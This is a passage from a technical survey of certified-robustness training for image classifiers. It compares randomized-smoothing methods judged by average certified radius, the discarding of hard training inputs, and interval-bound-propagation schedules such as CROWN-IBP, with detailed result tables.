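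On ImageNet, LipNeXt trained a separate network for each of two test radii and limited the training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, the same ratio Liu and colleagues used for their hinge on distances in 2019. With two billion parameters, the network for a radius of 36/255 reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, and the network for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%.

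## Removing hard inputs from training: randomized smoothing and the average certified radius

MACER, the clipped hinge and certificate regularization don't apply a robust term to misclassified inputs, but cross-entropy still trains the network on those inputs for most or all of the run. Sun and colleagues went further in 2025 and removed hard inputs from the training set. They start with Gaussian training. At a set epoch, they measure each training image's accuracy under noise, p_A, which is the share of its noisy copies that the network assigns to the true class. They then permanently remove the images whose p_A is below a threshold.

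Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 150 epochs, and images were discarded at epoch 60 or 70, with a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This removed 9% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0.

Sun and colleagues dropped difficult images from training to show that doing so raises the average certified radius (ACR), not to propose a better defence.

### What the average counts

An image with p_A below one half has a certified radius of zero, so raising its p_A from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing to the ACR. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76σ to the image's radius, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.78.

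Sun and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, so p_A = 1 on half the inputs and p_A = 0 on the other half. The other classifies every input correctly, with p_A = 0.9. Each classifier's ACR depends on the number of noisy copies used for the certificate, because more copies allow a higher confidence limit on p_A. The last row shows the same calculation for the standard test.

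| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.27 |

The order changes twice, and above 200 copies the constant classifier always ranks first. Sun and colleagues also prove that the constant classifier's ACR grows without limit as the number of copies increases. Going from 100,000 copies to 10 billion raises the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to about 6.1σ. Because this growth is extremely slow, the ranking at ordinary numbers of copies is the more serious problem.

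The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the standard test, the useful classifier certifies every input up to a radius of 1.27 and none beyond it, while the constant one certifies half of the inputs up to 3.81. The constant classifier has the higher ACR only because of radii above 1.27, which may not matter to anyone, and a single average can't show this.

With ten classes a constant classifier does worse, but on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 it would still have an ACR of 0.38, against 0.534 for Gaussian training. Real training can produce something close to a constant classifier. On MNIST, Jeong and Shin found that a large enough weight on their consistency term often gave a network the maximum certifiable radius on every input while its accuracy fell to chance.

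### Easy and hard inputs in existing methods

No training method optimises the ACR directly, so Sun and colleagues checked whether existing methods favour easy inputs anyway. They measured the average size of the gradient from easy inputs (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones (p_A below 0.5) in CIFAR-10 networks trained at σ = 0.5. SmoothMix, a 2021 method, trains on mixtures of clean and adversarial images.

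| Training | Ratio, easy to hard | Gradient, easy inputs | Gradient, hard inputs | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.45 | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 0.99 | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.74 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 5.60 | 5.62 | 0.68 |
| CAT-RS | 4.28 | 30.45 | 7.12 | 0.76 |

Gaussian training has a lower ratio than all the specialised methods, as one would expect from plain cross-entropy. The ratio is only a rough guide to the ACR, though, since the consistency method has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

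The distribution of p_A gives more direct evidence. After training, 20% to 50% of CIFAR-10 images have a p_A below one half, depending on the noise level. The specialised methods leave more images with p_A near 0 or near 1 than Gaussian training does. Gaussian training has the most images above any cut-off between 0.5 and about 0.65, and the other methods overtake it only at higher cut-offs. Sun and colleagues found a similar shift on ImageNet.

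They recommend reporting this distribution instead of the ACR, because the expected certified accuracy for any number of noisy copies can be computed from it without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with only 100 copies and 99% confidence requires a p_A of at least 0.81, which 31.6% of images reached in their network. The ACR has remained in use, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it to estimate how much robustness is lost with fewer copies.

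### CAT-RS: different losses for easy and hard inputs

CAT-RS, which has by far the highest ratio in the table, comes from Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. It reduces the demands on hard inputs without removing them. For each training image:

1. Make four noisy copies and take the share that the network classifies correctly as an estimate of p_A.
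2. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with four trials and this probability of success.
3. Apply cross-entropy only to the K copies with the lowest loss, or to the single easiest copy if K is 0.
4. If K is 4, add a worst-case term. To compute it, change the noise in each copy by up to 1.0 in the ℓ2 norm, so that the prediction moves as far as possible from a target, and penalise the largest difference found. The target is the vote distribution of a separately trained smoothed classifier.

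Jeong and colleagues argue that some noisy copies of a hard image are better left misclassified, because the network could only learn them by memorising the noise. For an easy image, random noise almost never produces a copy that the network gets wrong, so training has to search for one.

The random draw makes the cut-off gradual. By this reference's calculation, an image receives the worst-case term 97% of the time when its p_A is 0.99, 75% at 0.9, 17% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.2. An image that fails at one point can still receive the term later, because cross-entropy always trains on at least one of its copies.

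An ablation tests the parts separately. It uses a smaller network at σ = 0.5 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Loss | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all copies | 0.523 | 66.2% | 3.7% |
| Cross-entropy on the K easiest copies | 0.508 | 67.0% | 3.6% |
| All copies, plus worst-case term for every image | 0.694 | 62.4% | 17.6% |
| K easiest copies, plus worst-case term for every image | 0.706 | 59.7% | 18.5% |
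| K easiest copies, plus worst-case term only if K = 4 (CAT-RS) | 0.710 | 57.7% | 20.6% |

The last two rows compare the same worst-case term with and without the restriction to confident inputs. The restriction makes little difference to the ACR, raising it by 0.004, while repeated runs of CAT-RS with a larger network at this noise level had a standard deviation of 0.003. Clean accuracy falls by 2 points, or 20 images, although it should rise if the restriction protects accuracy on hard inputs. Most of the gain over plain cross-entropy comes from the worst-case term.

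### New figures for MACER and Gaussian training

Later evaluations changed the baselines for these comparisons. Each cell gives the ACR and clean accuracy of MACER on CIFAR-10.

| Evaluation of MACER | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 500 test images | 0.556 / 81% | 0.726 / 66% | 0.792 / 45% |
| Jeong and Shin, all 10,000 test images | 0.531 / 79.5% | 0.691 / 64.2% | 0.744 / 41.4% |
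| Sun and colleagues | 0.529 / 78.7% | 0.680 / 64.7% | 0.760 / 39.5% |

The original test used 500 consecutive images, which turned out to be easier than average. When Jeong and colleagues trained with MACER using five random seeds at σ = 0.5, the mean ACR on 2,000 test images was 0.670.

Gaussian training, by contrast, did better than in earlier comparisons, which had used one noisy copy of each image per step. Sun and colleagues used four, as CAT-RS does, and at σ = 0.25 their ACR was 0.486 instead of 0.424 and their clean accuracy 81.3% instead of 76.6%. MACER has lower clean accuracy than this stronger baseline at every noise level, by 2.6 points at σ = 0.25, 4.0 at σ = 0.5 and 12.0 at σ = 1.0. In the original results, it was 6 points ahead at σ = 0.25. MACER's ACR is still much higher at the two higher noise levels.

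### Discarding on its own

Sun and colleagues combined discarding with two other changes, but they also tested it alone. At σ = 0.5, their ablation lists an ACR of 0.525 for plain Gaussian training, while their main comparison lists 0.562. The lower baseline matches Jeong and Shin's older one in ACR and in certified accuracy at every radius, so Sun and colleagues probably reused that network, which was trained on one noisy copy per image. The table shows both baselines.

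| σ | Training | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | With discarding | 0.515 | 81.2% | 53.7% | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian, ablation baseline | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% |
| 0.5 | Gaussian, main comparison | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | With discarding | 0.627 | 68.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% |
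| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | With discarding | 0.665 | 46.8% | 37.6% | 28.7% |

In the ablation at σ = 0.5, discarding a fifth of the images appears to raise clean accuracy from 65.7% to 68.4%. Compared with the stronger baseline, discarding does not improve clean accuracy, and the gain in ACR shrinks from 0.102 to 0.065. Discarding therefore leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged at the two lower noise levels. At σ = 1.0, where it removes 42% of the images, clean accuracy falls by 4.7 points.

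This is harsher than the skipping in MACER or the clipped hinge. Discarding an image removes its classification loss as well as any robust term, and the image can't return if the network improves. The threshold can also remove correctly classified images. With ten classes, the correct class wins the vote with a p_A of 0.45 if no other class has more than 0.3. MACER would count that image as correct and train to enlarge its radius, while a threshold of 0.5 would remove it.

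Part of the gain may come from more training on easy images rather than from the absence of hard ones. Sun and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so the remaining images appeared more often. At σ = 1.0, each one went through the network about 155 times after the discarding, instead of 90.

Another of their modifications, reweighting, helps to separate the two. It keeps every image but samples those with a larger estimated radius more often, up to 1.64 times as often as the hardest images by this reference's calculation. Their third modification, adversarial noise, replaces a random noise sample with one of the same length that the network misclassifies. Each table cell gives ACR and clean accuracy.

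| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, four copies | 0.486 / 81.3% | 0.562 / 68.7% | 0.534 / 51.5% |
| Discarding | 0.515 / 81.2% | 0.627 / 68.4% | 0.665 / 46.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.512 / 81.3% | 0.662 / 68.1% | 0.695 / 49.9% |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.523 / 81.1% | 0.672 / 68.5% | 0.736 / 48.8% |
| Reweighting and adversarial noise | 0.554 / 75.0% | 0.741 / 56.1% | 0.818 / 39.7% |
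| All three | 0.564 / 76.6% | 0.760 / 59.3% | 0.844 / 42.0% |

At the two higher noise levels, reweighting alone achieves a higher ACR than discarding alone. At σ = 1.0 it also loses less clean accuracy. Reweighting thus provides most of the benefit of discarding without removing any image from training. Combining the two still improves on reweighting alone, especially at σ = 1.0.

The timing of discarding also matters. In the full method at σ = 0.5, the ACR was 0.738 when discarding started at epoch 50, 0.760 at epoch 70 and 0.738 at epoch 130. Sun and colleagues explain that early discarding removes images the network would still have learned, but the other two modifications start at the same epoch, so the test does not isolate the effect of discarding. The threshold had little effect. Across six values, the ACR stayed between 0.740 and 0.760, and clean accuracy between 59.2% and 60.0%.

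### Concentration or abandonment

The argument for skipping hard inputs is that a network has limited capacity and should use it on inputs where robustness is attainable. The last two rows of the table above support this. When training strongly favors large radii, removing the hard images raises the ACR and increases clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Evidently, the hard images were interfering with the network's learning of other images that it could learn.

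Sun and colleagues take the opposite view. Their example is a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces. They found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with a customised model. Seven of these based the claim on the ACR without an improvement at every radius. Their own full method has the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, but its clean accuracy is 5 to 10 points below that of Gaussian training.

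They suggest a fairer comparison, which takes the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. Applied to their own results, it gives these figures:

| Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Discarding alone | 81.2% | 69.3% | 53.7% | 39.4% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 12.6% |
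| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| All three modifications | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

Discarding alone beats Gaussian training at every positive radius and is only 0.1 points behind at radius 0. The method that Sun and colleagues built to exploit the ACR also beats CAT-RS at every radius. Concentrating on easy inputs therefore helps anyone who needs a particular radius, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge the field's progress at large radii. But this comparison can use a different network for each radius, so it does not show how much accuracy a single network loses at other radii. A user who needs a radius of 1.5 would choose σ = 1.0, where discarding lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points.

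*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discards inputs less drastically. It trains an estimator that chooses a noise level for each input, and drops training inputs whose certified radius is zero at every available level. These inputs have no best noise level for the estimator to learn, and dropping them does not change the classifier, which is already fixed.

### The opposite choice in adversarial training

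Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that misclassified inputs need more attention in attack-based training. They adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then retrained it from scratch, leaving the misclassified 13% unperturbed and attacking the rest. Robustness on the test set dropped sharply. Leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed instead had only a slight effect.

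That experiment gives misclassified images an ordinary classification loss and no robust term, much as MACER does, but its result suggests the opposite conclusion. One difference is that its list of exempt images was fixed, so an image stayed exempt even if the new network learned to classify it. MACER adds the robust term as soon as the prediction is correct. The experiment also had fewer misclassified images, 13%, and many of them may have been learnable, while smoothing at σ = 1.0 leaves around half of all images misclassified.

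Wang and colleagues built their method, MART, on this finding. Its loss has an adversarial term for every image and a second term that penalises differences between the predictions on the clean and the attacked image. They multiply the second term by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class on the clean image, so an image with p = 0.1 gets 18 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. The network can reduce the second term by making its prediction more stable, even on an image it cannot classify correctly. Jeong and Shin's consistency term for smoothing works similarly.

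Other adversarial training researchers disagree. *A3T* (2022) attributes misclassification to nearby examples of other classes and reduces the influence of misclassified images on the decision boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) gives more weight to images close to the boundary. These methods train against attacks and do not certify robustness, so their results do not settle what works best for a certified loss.

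### Which classes lose

Some classes contain more hard images than others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy by class after Gaussian training on CIFAR-10. The smoothed classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles at σ = 0.12, and 22% of cats and 68% of ships at σ = 1.0. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found the same pattern in certified error, which was high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships.

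Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the classes. If the region of one class lies inside that of another, many noisy copies of images from the inner class cross the boundary, and the region that the smoothed classifier assigns to that class shrinks as σ grows. The ACR can hide this effect. When σ increased from 0.12 to 1.0, the ACR rose from 0.28 to 0.50, while accuracy on the worst class fell from about 68% to 21%.

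A single threshold on p_A would therefore probably remove many more cats than ships, and the network would train on fewer cats from then on. Sun and colleagues report only the total share of images removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) described the worst-class robustness of smoothed classifiers as still unexplored. They derive a bound on the worst class's error from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. The bound depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue, so they add a penalty on that eigenvalue to the training loss. They report that this significantly improves certified robustness for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

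## Growing the perturbation radius from zero: interval bound propagation

The IBP training method of Gowal and colleagues uses cross-entropy for its robust term, so every input contributes to the loss, including those that are misclassified and those that IBP has already certified. During training, the perturbation radius starts at zero and rises over thousands of steps. Without this ramp, the networks did not learn at all.

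### The mixed loss

For one input, the loss is

κ · CE(clean scores) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case scores)

where CE is cross-entropy. The worst-case scores combine IBP's lower limit for the true class with its upper limits for all other classes.

Two quantities change during training. The weight κ falls linearly from 1 to 1/2, while ε rises linearly from 0 to the training radius. (Gowal and colleagues also tried a final κ of 0 and kept whichever value gave the better result.)

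The small network used earlier to explain IBP shows the effect. Its margin is h1 − 0.25·h2, and at the input (0.6, 0.2) its certified margin is 0.2 − 2.5ε. With a training radius of 0.15 and the weights held fixed, the ramp gives these values:

| ε | κ | Certified margin | Worst-case cross-entropy | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.075 | 0.656 | 0.608 |
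| 0.10 | 0.67 | −0.050 | 0.718 | 0.638 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.175 | 0.784 | 0.691 |

Training would change the weights in response. If w is the weight on h2, the certified margin is (0.4 − 2ε) − w·(0.8 + 2ε), so reducing w raises the margin more when ε is larger. At ε = 0.15, reducing w from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the margin from −0.175 to 0.045, which certifies the input.

Gowal and colleagues also compared cross-entropy with a softplus as the robust term. The softplus, a hinge with a rounded corner, was applied to the margin over each wrong class separately. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, cross-entropy lowered the median verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) of their large network from 18.03% to 16.33%, and that of their small one from 26.21% to 24.94%. They report that cross-entropy also beat a plain hinge, but give figures only for the softplus. Since the slope of a softplus never reaches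 zero, these figures do not show whether certified inputs should stop contributing to the gradient.

### Why the full radius fails at the start

In the example, h1 is the evidence for the true class. Its lower limit is 0.4 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.2. Beyond that radius, h1 adds nothing to the certified margin under IBP, so raising its weight no longer improves the bound. The certified margin is then −w·(0.8 + 2ε), and the network can only improve it by reducing w. The best margin it can reach this way is zero, the same as that of a network that gives both classes equal scores on every input.

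This problem occurs in deep networks at much smaller radii, because the intervals widen from layer to layer. Suppose an untrained network has a clean margin of 0.2 on an image and a certified margin of −50. Halving the weights of the last layer raises the certified margin to −25, while learning to recognise the image better might raise it by 1 or 2. Gradient descent therefore mostly shrinks the weights. If they shrink to zero, all certified margins are zero and the cross-entropy for ten classes is 2.3, down from about 50.

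This seems to have happened when Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 without a ramp. None exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is exactly the share of test images that show the digit 1. Because 1 is also the most common digit in the training set, the best of these networks had probably learned to answer "1" every time.

A ramp avoids the collapse because a small ε gives narrow intervals. The clean margin then accounts for most of the certified margin, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to classify well. As ε grows, training can reduce the weights that widen the intervals most while keeping those needed for classification.

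### The original schedules

Training began with ordinary classification, followed by the ramp and then a long period at the full radius. The durations below are in training steps, except for one column that gives the ramp length in epochs.

| Dataset | Clean training | Ramp | Ramp in epochs | Full radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17 | 48,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,600 | 45,000 |
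| SVHN | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,100 | 45,000 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 10,000 | 100,000 | 80 | 90,000 |

The ramp takes a sixth of training on MNIST and half on the other datasets. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the learning rate first drops shortly after the ramp ends, so the network trains at the full learning rate while the radius grows.

Each step took little compute. On MNIST, an epoch for the small network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for the linear-relaxation method of Eric Wong and colleagues. Training on CIFAR-10 took a lot of compute because Gowal and colleagues ran 3,200 epochs, using 32 of Google's TPU processors.

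### Results, and an undisclosed extra loss

The next table gives the verified errors published in 2018. MNIST and SVHN radii are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The "exact" column gives results from the slow solver with a time limit, and the "IBP" column gives results from interval bounds alone.

| Dataset | Test radius | Training radius | Best earlier result | Exact | IBP | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
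| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 1.06% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10.21% | 4.48% | 4.53% | 1.66% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 1.66% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 14.88% | 15.01% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2.2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8.8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 50.51% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.011 | 37.56% | 37.60% | 39.35% | 14.82% |

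IBP did best at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it did worse than Wong and colleagues' method, and on SVHN it matched the best earlier result. On the reduced ImageNet at 1/255, its verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. This was the first nontrivial certificate on that dataset, but the clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training.

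The best-known of these improvements, a drop in verified error from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10, came partly from an adversarial loss that the 2018 paper does not describe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues learned of this loss from Gowal's team and report it in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). Without it, the verified error was 72.91% with the exact solver and 73.52% with IBP alone, so the mixed loss and the ramp account for about half of the reported gain over 78.22%. An earlier method had already reached 73.33%, at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255.

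### How the bounds become tight

The "exact" and "IBP" columns are close for most networks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the exact solver lowers the verified error by only 0.5 points, although IBP proves almost nothing about an ordinary network. The gap is largest, 5.9 points, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where a small training radius does less to tighten the network's bounds.

Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on 13 points in the plane to see how the IBP bounds tighten. At several stages of training, they densely sampled inputs around one point and compared the resulting outputs with the IBP box. The box was much too large at first and fitted the outputs more closely as training went on.

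The example network shows one way this can happen. While both hidden units are active, a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by up to 2ε, but IBP's estimate is 2.5ε. The ratio of the two, 0.80, measures how tight the bound is. Reducing the weight on h2 from 0.25 to 0.05, the change that certified the input, leaves the true effect at 2ε but lowers IBP's estimate to 2.1ε, so the ratio rises to 0.95.

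*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves a general result of this kind for deep networks without activation functions. Under certain conditions on the weights, a small gradient step on the part of the loss that comes from ε never makes the bound looser. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, but their behavior is consistent with it.

The weights adapt to IBP in particular. Zhang and colleagues verified IBP-trained networks with CROWN, a method based on linear bounds that is usually tighter than IBP. On MNIST at radius 0.3, verified error rose from 10.68% with IBP to 65.26% with CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, it rose from 73.34% to 82.68%.

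### Training at a larger radius than the test radius

All but one of the networks in the results table were trained at a larger radius than the one used to test them. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the training radius was 10% larger. On MNIST, it was up to twice the test radius, and a single network trained at 0.4 gave the best results at test radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

A larger training radius helps by reducing overfitting. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a network trained and tested at a radius of 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. Adding a small penalty on the size of the weights raised the training error to 0.98% and lowered the test error to 3.60%. A larger training radius also makes the training task harder, so the network can't fit it perfectly.

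Their MNIST results allow a rough estimate of the gain and the drawback. They trained eight medium-sized networks at the test radius and another network, with the same architecture as one of the eight, at a larger radius. For all nine, they used CROWN-IBP, their own variant of IBP training, without a clean loss. Of the eight, the table shows the one with the median verified error.

| Test radius | Trained at test radius: verified / clean error | Larger training radius | Verified / clean error |
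|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.63% / 1.05% | 0.2 | 2.77% / 1.44% |
| 0.2 | 6.42% / 1.33% | 0.4 | 6.65% / 3.84% |
| 0.3 | 8.47% / 1.52% | 0.4 | 9.25% / 3.84% |

At a test radius of 0.1, doubling the training radius halved the verified error and slightly reduced clean accuracy. At 0.2 and 0.3, it did not reduce the verified error and more than doubled the clean error. The schedules also differed, so small differences mean little, but a larger training radius seems to help only where the network would otherwise overfit.

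### What happens when the ramp is hurried

Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, ramped up ε over 4,000 steps instead of the 10,000 in the original MNIST schedule. With the small network and a target radius of 0.4, IBP training failed to converge. The interval widths in the hidden layers stabilized in successful runs but not in the failed one.

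On CIFAR-10 they kept the original ramp, and training still stalled. The large network, with a target radius of 4/255, quickly reached a clean error of about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. This is weaker evidence of instability than the MNIST failure, because Morawiecki and colleagues give the length of the original CIFAR-10 ramp as 150 epochs, so most or all of the stall fell within the ramp. If they measured verified error at the full radius, a high error would be expected while the network was still training at a smaller one.

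Their remedy is an extra term in the loss, the sum over all layers of

‖upper limits − lower limits‖²

In the example network, each hidden unit has an interval of width 4ε, so the hidden layer contributes 2 · (4ε)² = 32ε² to the penalty. This is zero at the start of the ramp and 0.72 at ε = 0.15. The penalty acts directly on the intervals of each layer, whereas the ordinary robust term influences early layers only through the final scores. The penalty also continues to tighten the intervals when the final bound is too loose to guide training usefully.

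With the penalty, the MNIST network converged on the faster ramp, and verified error on CIFAR-10 fell steadily from the start. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it was more than 20 points lower than with plain IBP after 100 epochs. The effect on the finished networks was less consistent:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Plain IBP | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | small | 20.74% | 21.31% |
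| MNIST, 0.4 | medium | 17.50% | 16.53% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | large | 15.01% | 15.58% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | small | 60.87% | 53.97% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | medium | 55.95% | 54.32% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | large | 52.37% | 59.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | medium | 100% | 61.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 65.89% | 63.89% |

On MNIST, the penalty changed the final verified error little, and on SVHN it helped the small network but hurt the large one. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that large networks learn quickly with the penalty and then overfit for the rest of a training schedule designed for plain IBP.

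The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to believe. With the penalty, even the small network had a verified error of 60.12%, or a certified accuracy of 39.88%. That is over 4 points higher than MTL-IBP in the 2024 benchmark or the 2026 competition network at the same radius. One possible cause is the scale of the perturbation. Gowal and colleagues found that another group had applied its radius after normalising the pixel values, which made the real perturbation almost four times smaller. Morawiecki and colleagues also normalised their CIFAR-10 images, but it is uncertain whether they made the same mistake.

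### CROWN-IBP: tighter bounds during the ramp

Gowal and colleagues had suggested using a tighter but slower bound in the early stages of training. Zhang and colleagues did this with CROWN-IBP, which computes a second lower bound on the margin in four steps:

1. Run IBP forward to get an interval for every hidden unit.
2. Replace each ReLU by straight lines. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is already linear there. Otherwise, put one line above it and one below.
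3. Work backwards from the margin, choosing the line that gives the lower result each time, until the bound is a linear function of the input.
4. Take the minimum of that function over the allowed inputs.

Unlike IBP, the backward pass accounts for hidden units sharing the same inputs. In the example, both hidden units stay active for ε below 0.2, so the backward pass needs no approximation and the linear bound equals the true worst-case margin, 0.2 − 2ε.

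At large radii, IBP's bound can instead be tighter than CROWN's. At ε = 0.35, the input to h1's ReLU ranges from −0.3 to 1.1. CROWN's lower line drops to −0.3, although the ReLU's output can't be negative. The resulting bound on the margin is −0.5, whereas IBP uses 0 as the lower bound on h1 and gives −0.375. This may partly explain why CROWN did so badly on networks trained with IBP.

CROWN-IBP therefore begins with the linear bound and gradually switches to IBP. It puts the following margin into the robust cross-entropy:

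β · (linear bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound)

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. The weight β falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises to its full value, so the rest of training uses IBP alone. Besides tightness at large radii, Zhang and colleagues dropped the linear bound because of a problem they saw in a small MNIST network trained entirely with Wong and colleagues' linear relaxation. At about ε = 0.2, the weights of one layer stopped growing and began to shrink, and verified error rose. They suspect that such methods tighten their bounds by shrinking the weights, which leaves the network too little capacity.

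CROWN-IBP gave lower verified and clean errors than IBP on Gowal and colleagues' large network for every κ schedule. Each cell gives verified error, then clean error.

| Dataset and radius | κ | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 throughout | 9.76% / 3.45% | 7.65% / 2.84% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | from 1 to 0.5 | 8.47% / 2.12% | 7.02% / 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | from 1 to 0 | 8.73% / 2.74% | 7.03% / 2.17% |
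| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 throughout | 71.22% / 59.41% | 66.94% / 54.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | from 1 to 0.5 | 72.68% / 49.01% | 69.55% / 45.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | from 1 to 0 | 70.81% / 58.43% | 67.76% / 55.27% |

In the table, ending IBP training on CIFAR-10 with a clean-loss weight of κ = 0.5 instead of 0 raised clean accuracy by 9.4 points and lowered certified accuracy by 1.9 points. The starting value of κ had little effect in comparison.

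At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training because linear bounds work better at small radii. Their network's verified error was 46.03%, compared with 49.98% for Gowal and colleagues' network when verified with an exact solver. Computing the linear bounds makes training take 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP alone.

### Different architectures, ramp lengths and repeated runs

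Zhang and colleagues tested stability by training 18 architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the best, median and worst verified error in each group.

| Dataset and radius | Networks | κ | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 10 small | 0 | 16.7 / 18.9 / 37.4% | 15.4 / 18.6 / 24.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 8 medium | 0 | 15.2 / 16.5 / 19.0% | 13.0 / 13.4 / 14.3% |
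| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 9 small | 0 | 72.1 / 73.3 / 73.9% | 71.3 / 72.2 / 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8 medium | 0 | 72.8 / 73.2 / 73.8% | 70.8 / 71.6 / 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8 medium | 1 to 0.5 | 74.8 / 75.6 / 97.9% | 73.5 / 74.7 / 76.7% |

For the small MNIST networks, tighter early bounds barely changed the median but improved the worst result by 13 points. One medium CIFAR-10 network failed almost completely under IBP, with a verified error of 97.9%, even though its loss included the clean term that should stabilise training. No network failed this way under CROWN-IBP.

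They also varied the length of the ramp, from 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10. With short ramps and κ = 0, IBP failed to converge on some architectures. CROWN-IBP generally did better than IBP at each ramp length.

Random variation between runs was small. Zhang and colleagues trained ten of the MNIST architectures five times each with CROWN-IBP at four radii. The standard deviation of the verified error was at most 0.3 points in most cases and never above 0.9. They did not run this test for IBP, but Gowal and colleagues had trained their large MNIST network ten times at a radius of 0.4, and the middle half of the runs had verified errors between 16.00% and 16.74%. Plain IBP can thus be reproducible too with a suitable ramp, but it is unreliable when the architecture or the schedule changes.

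### Stability and final accuracy

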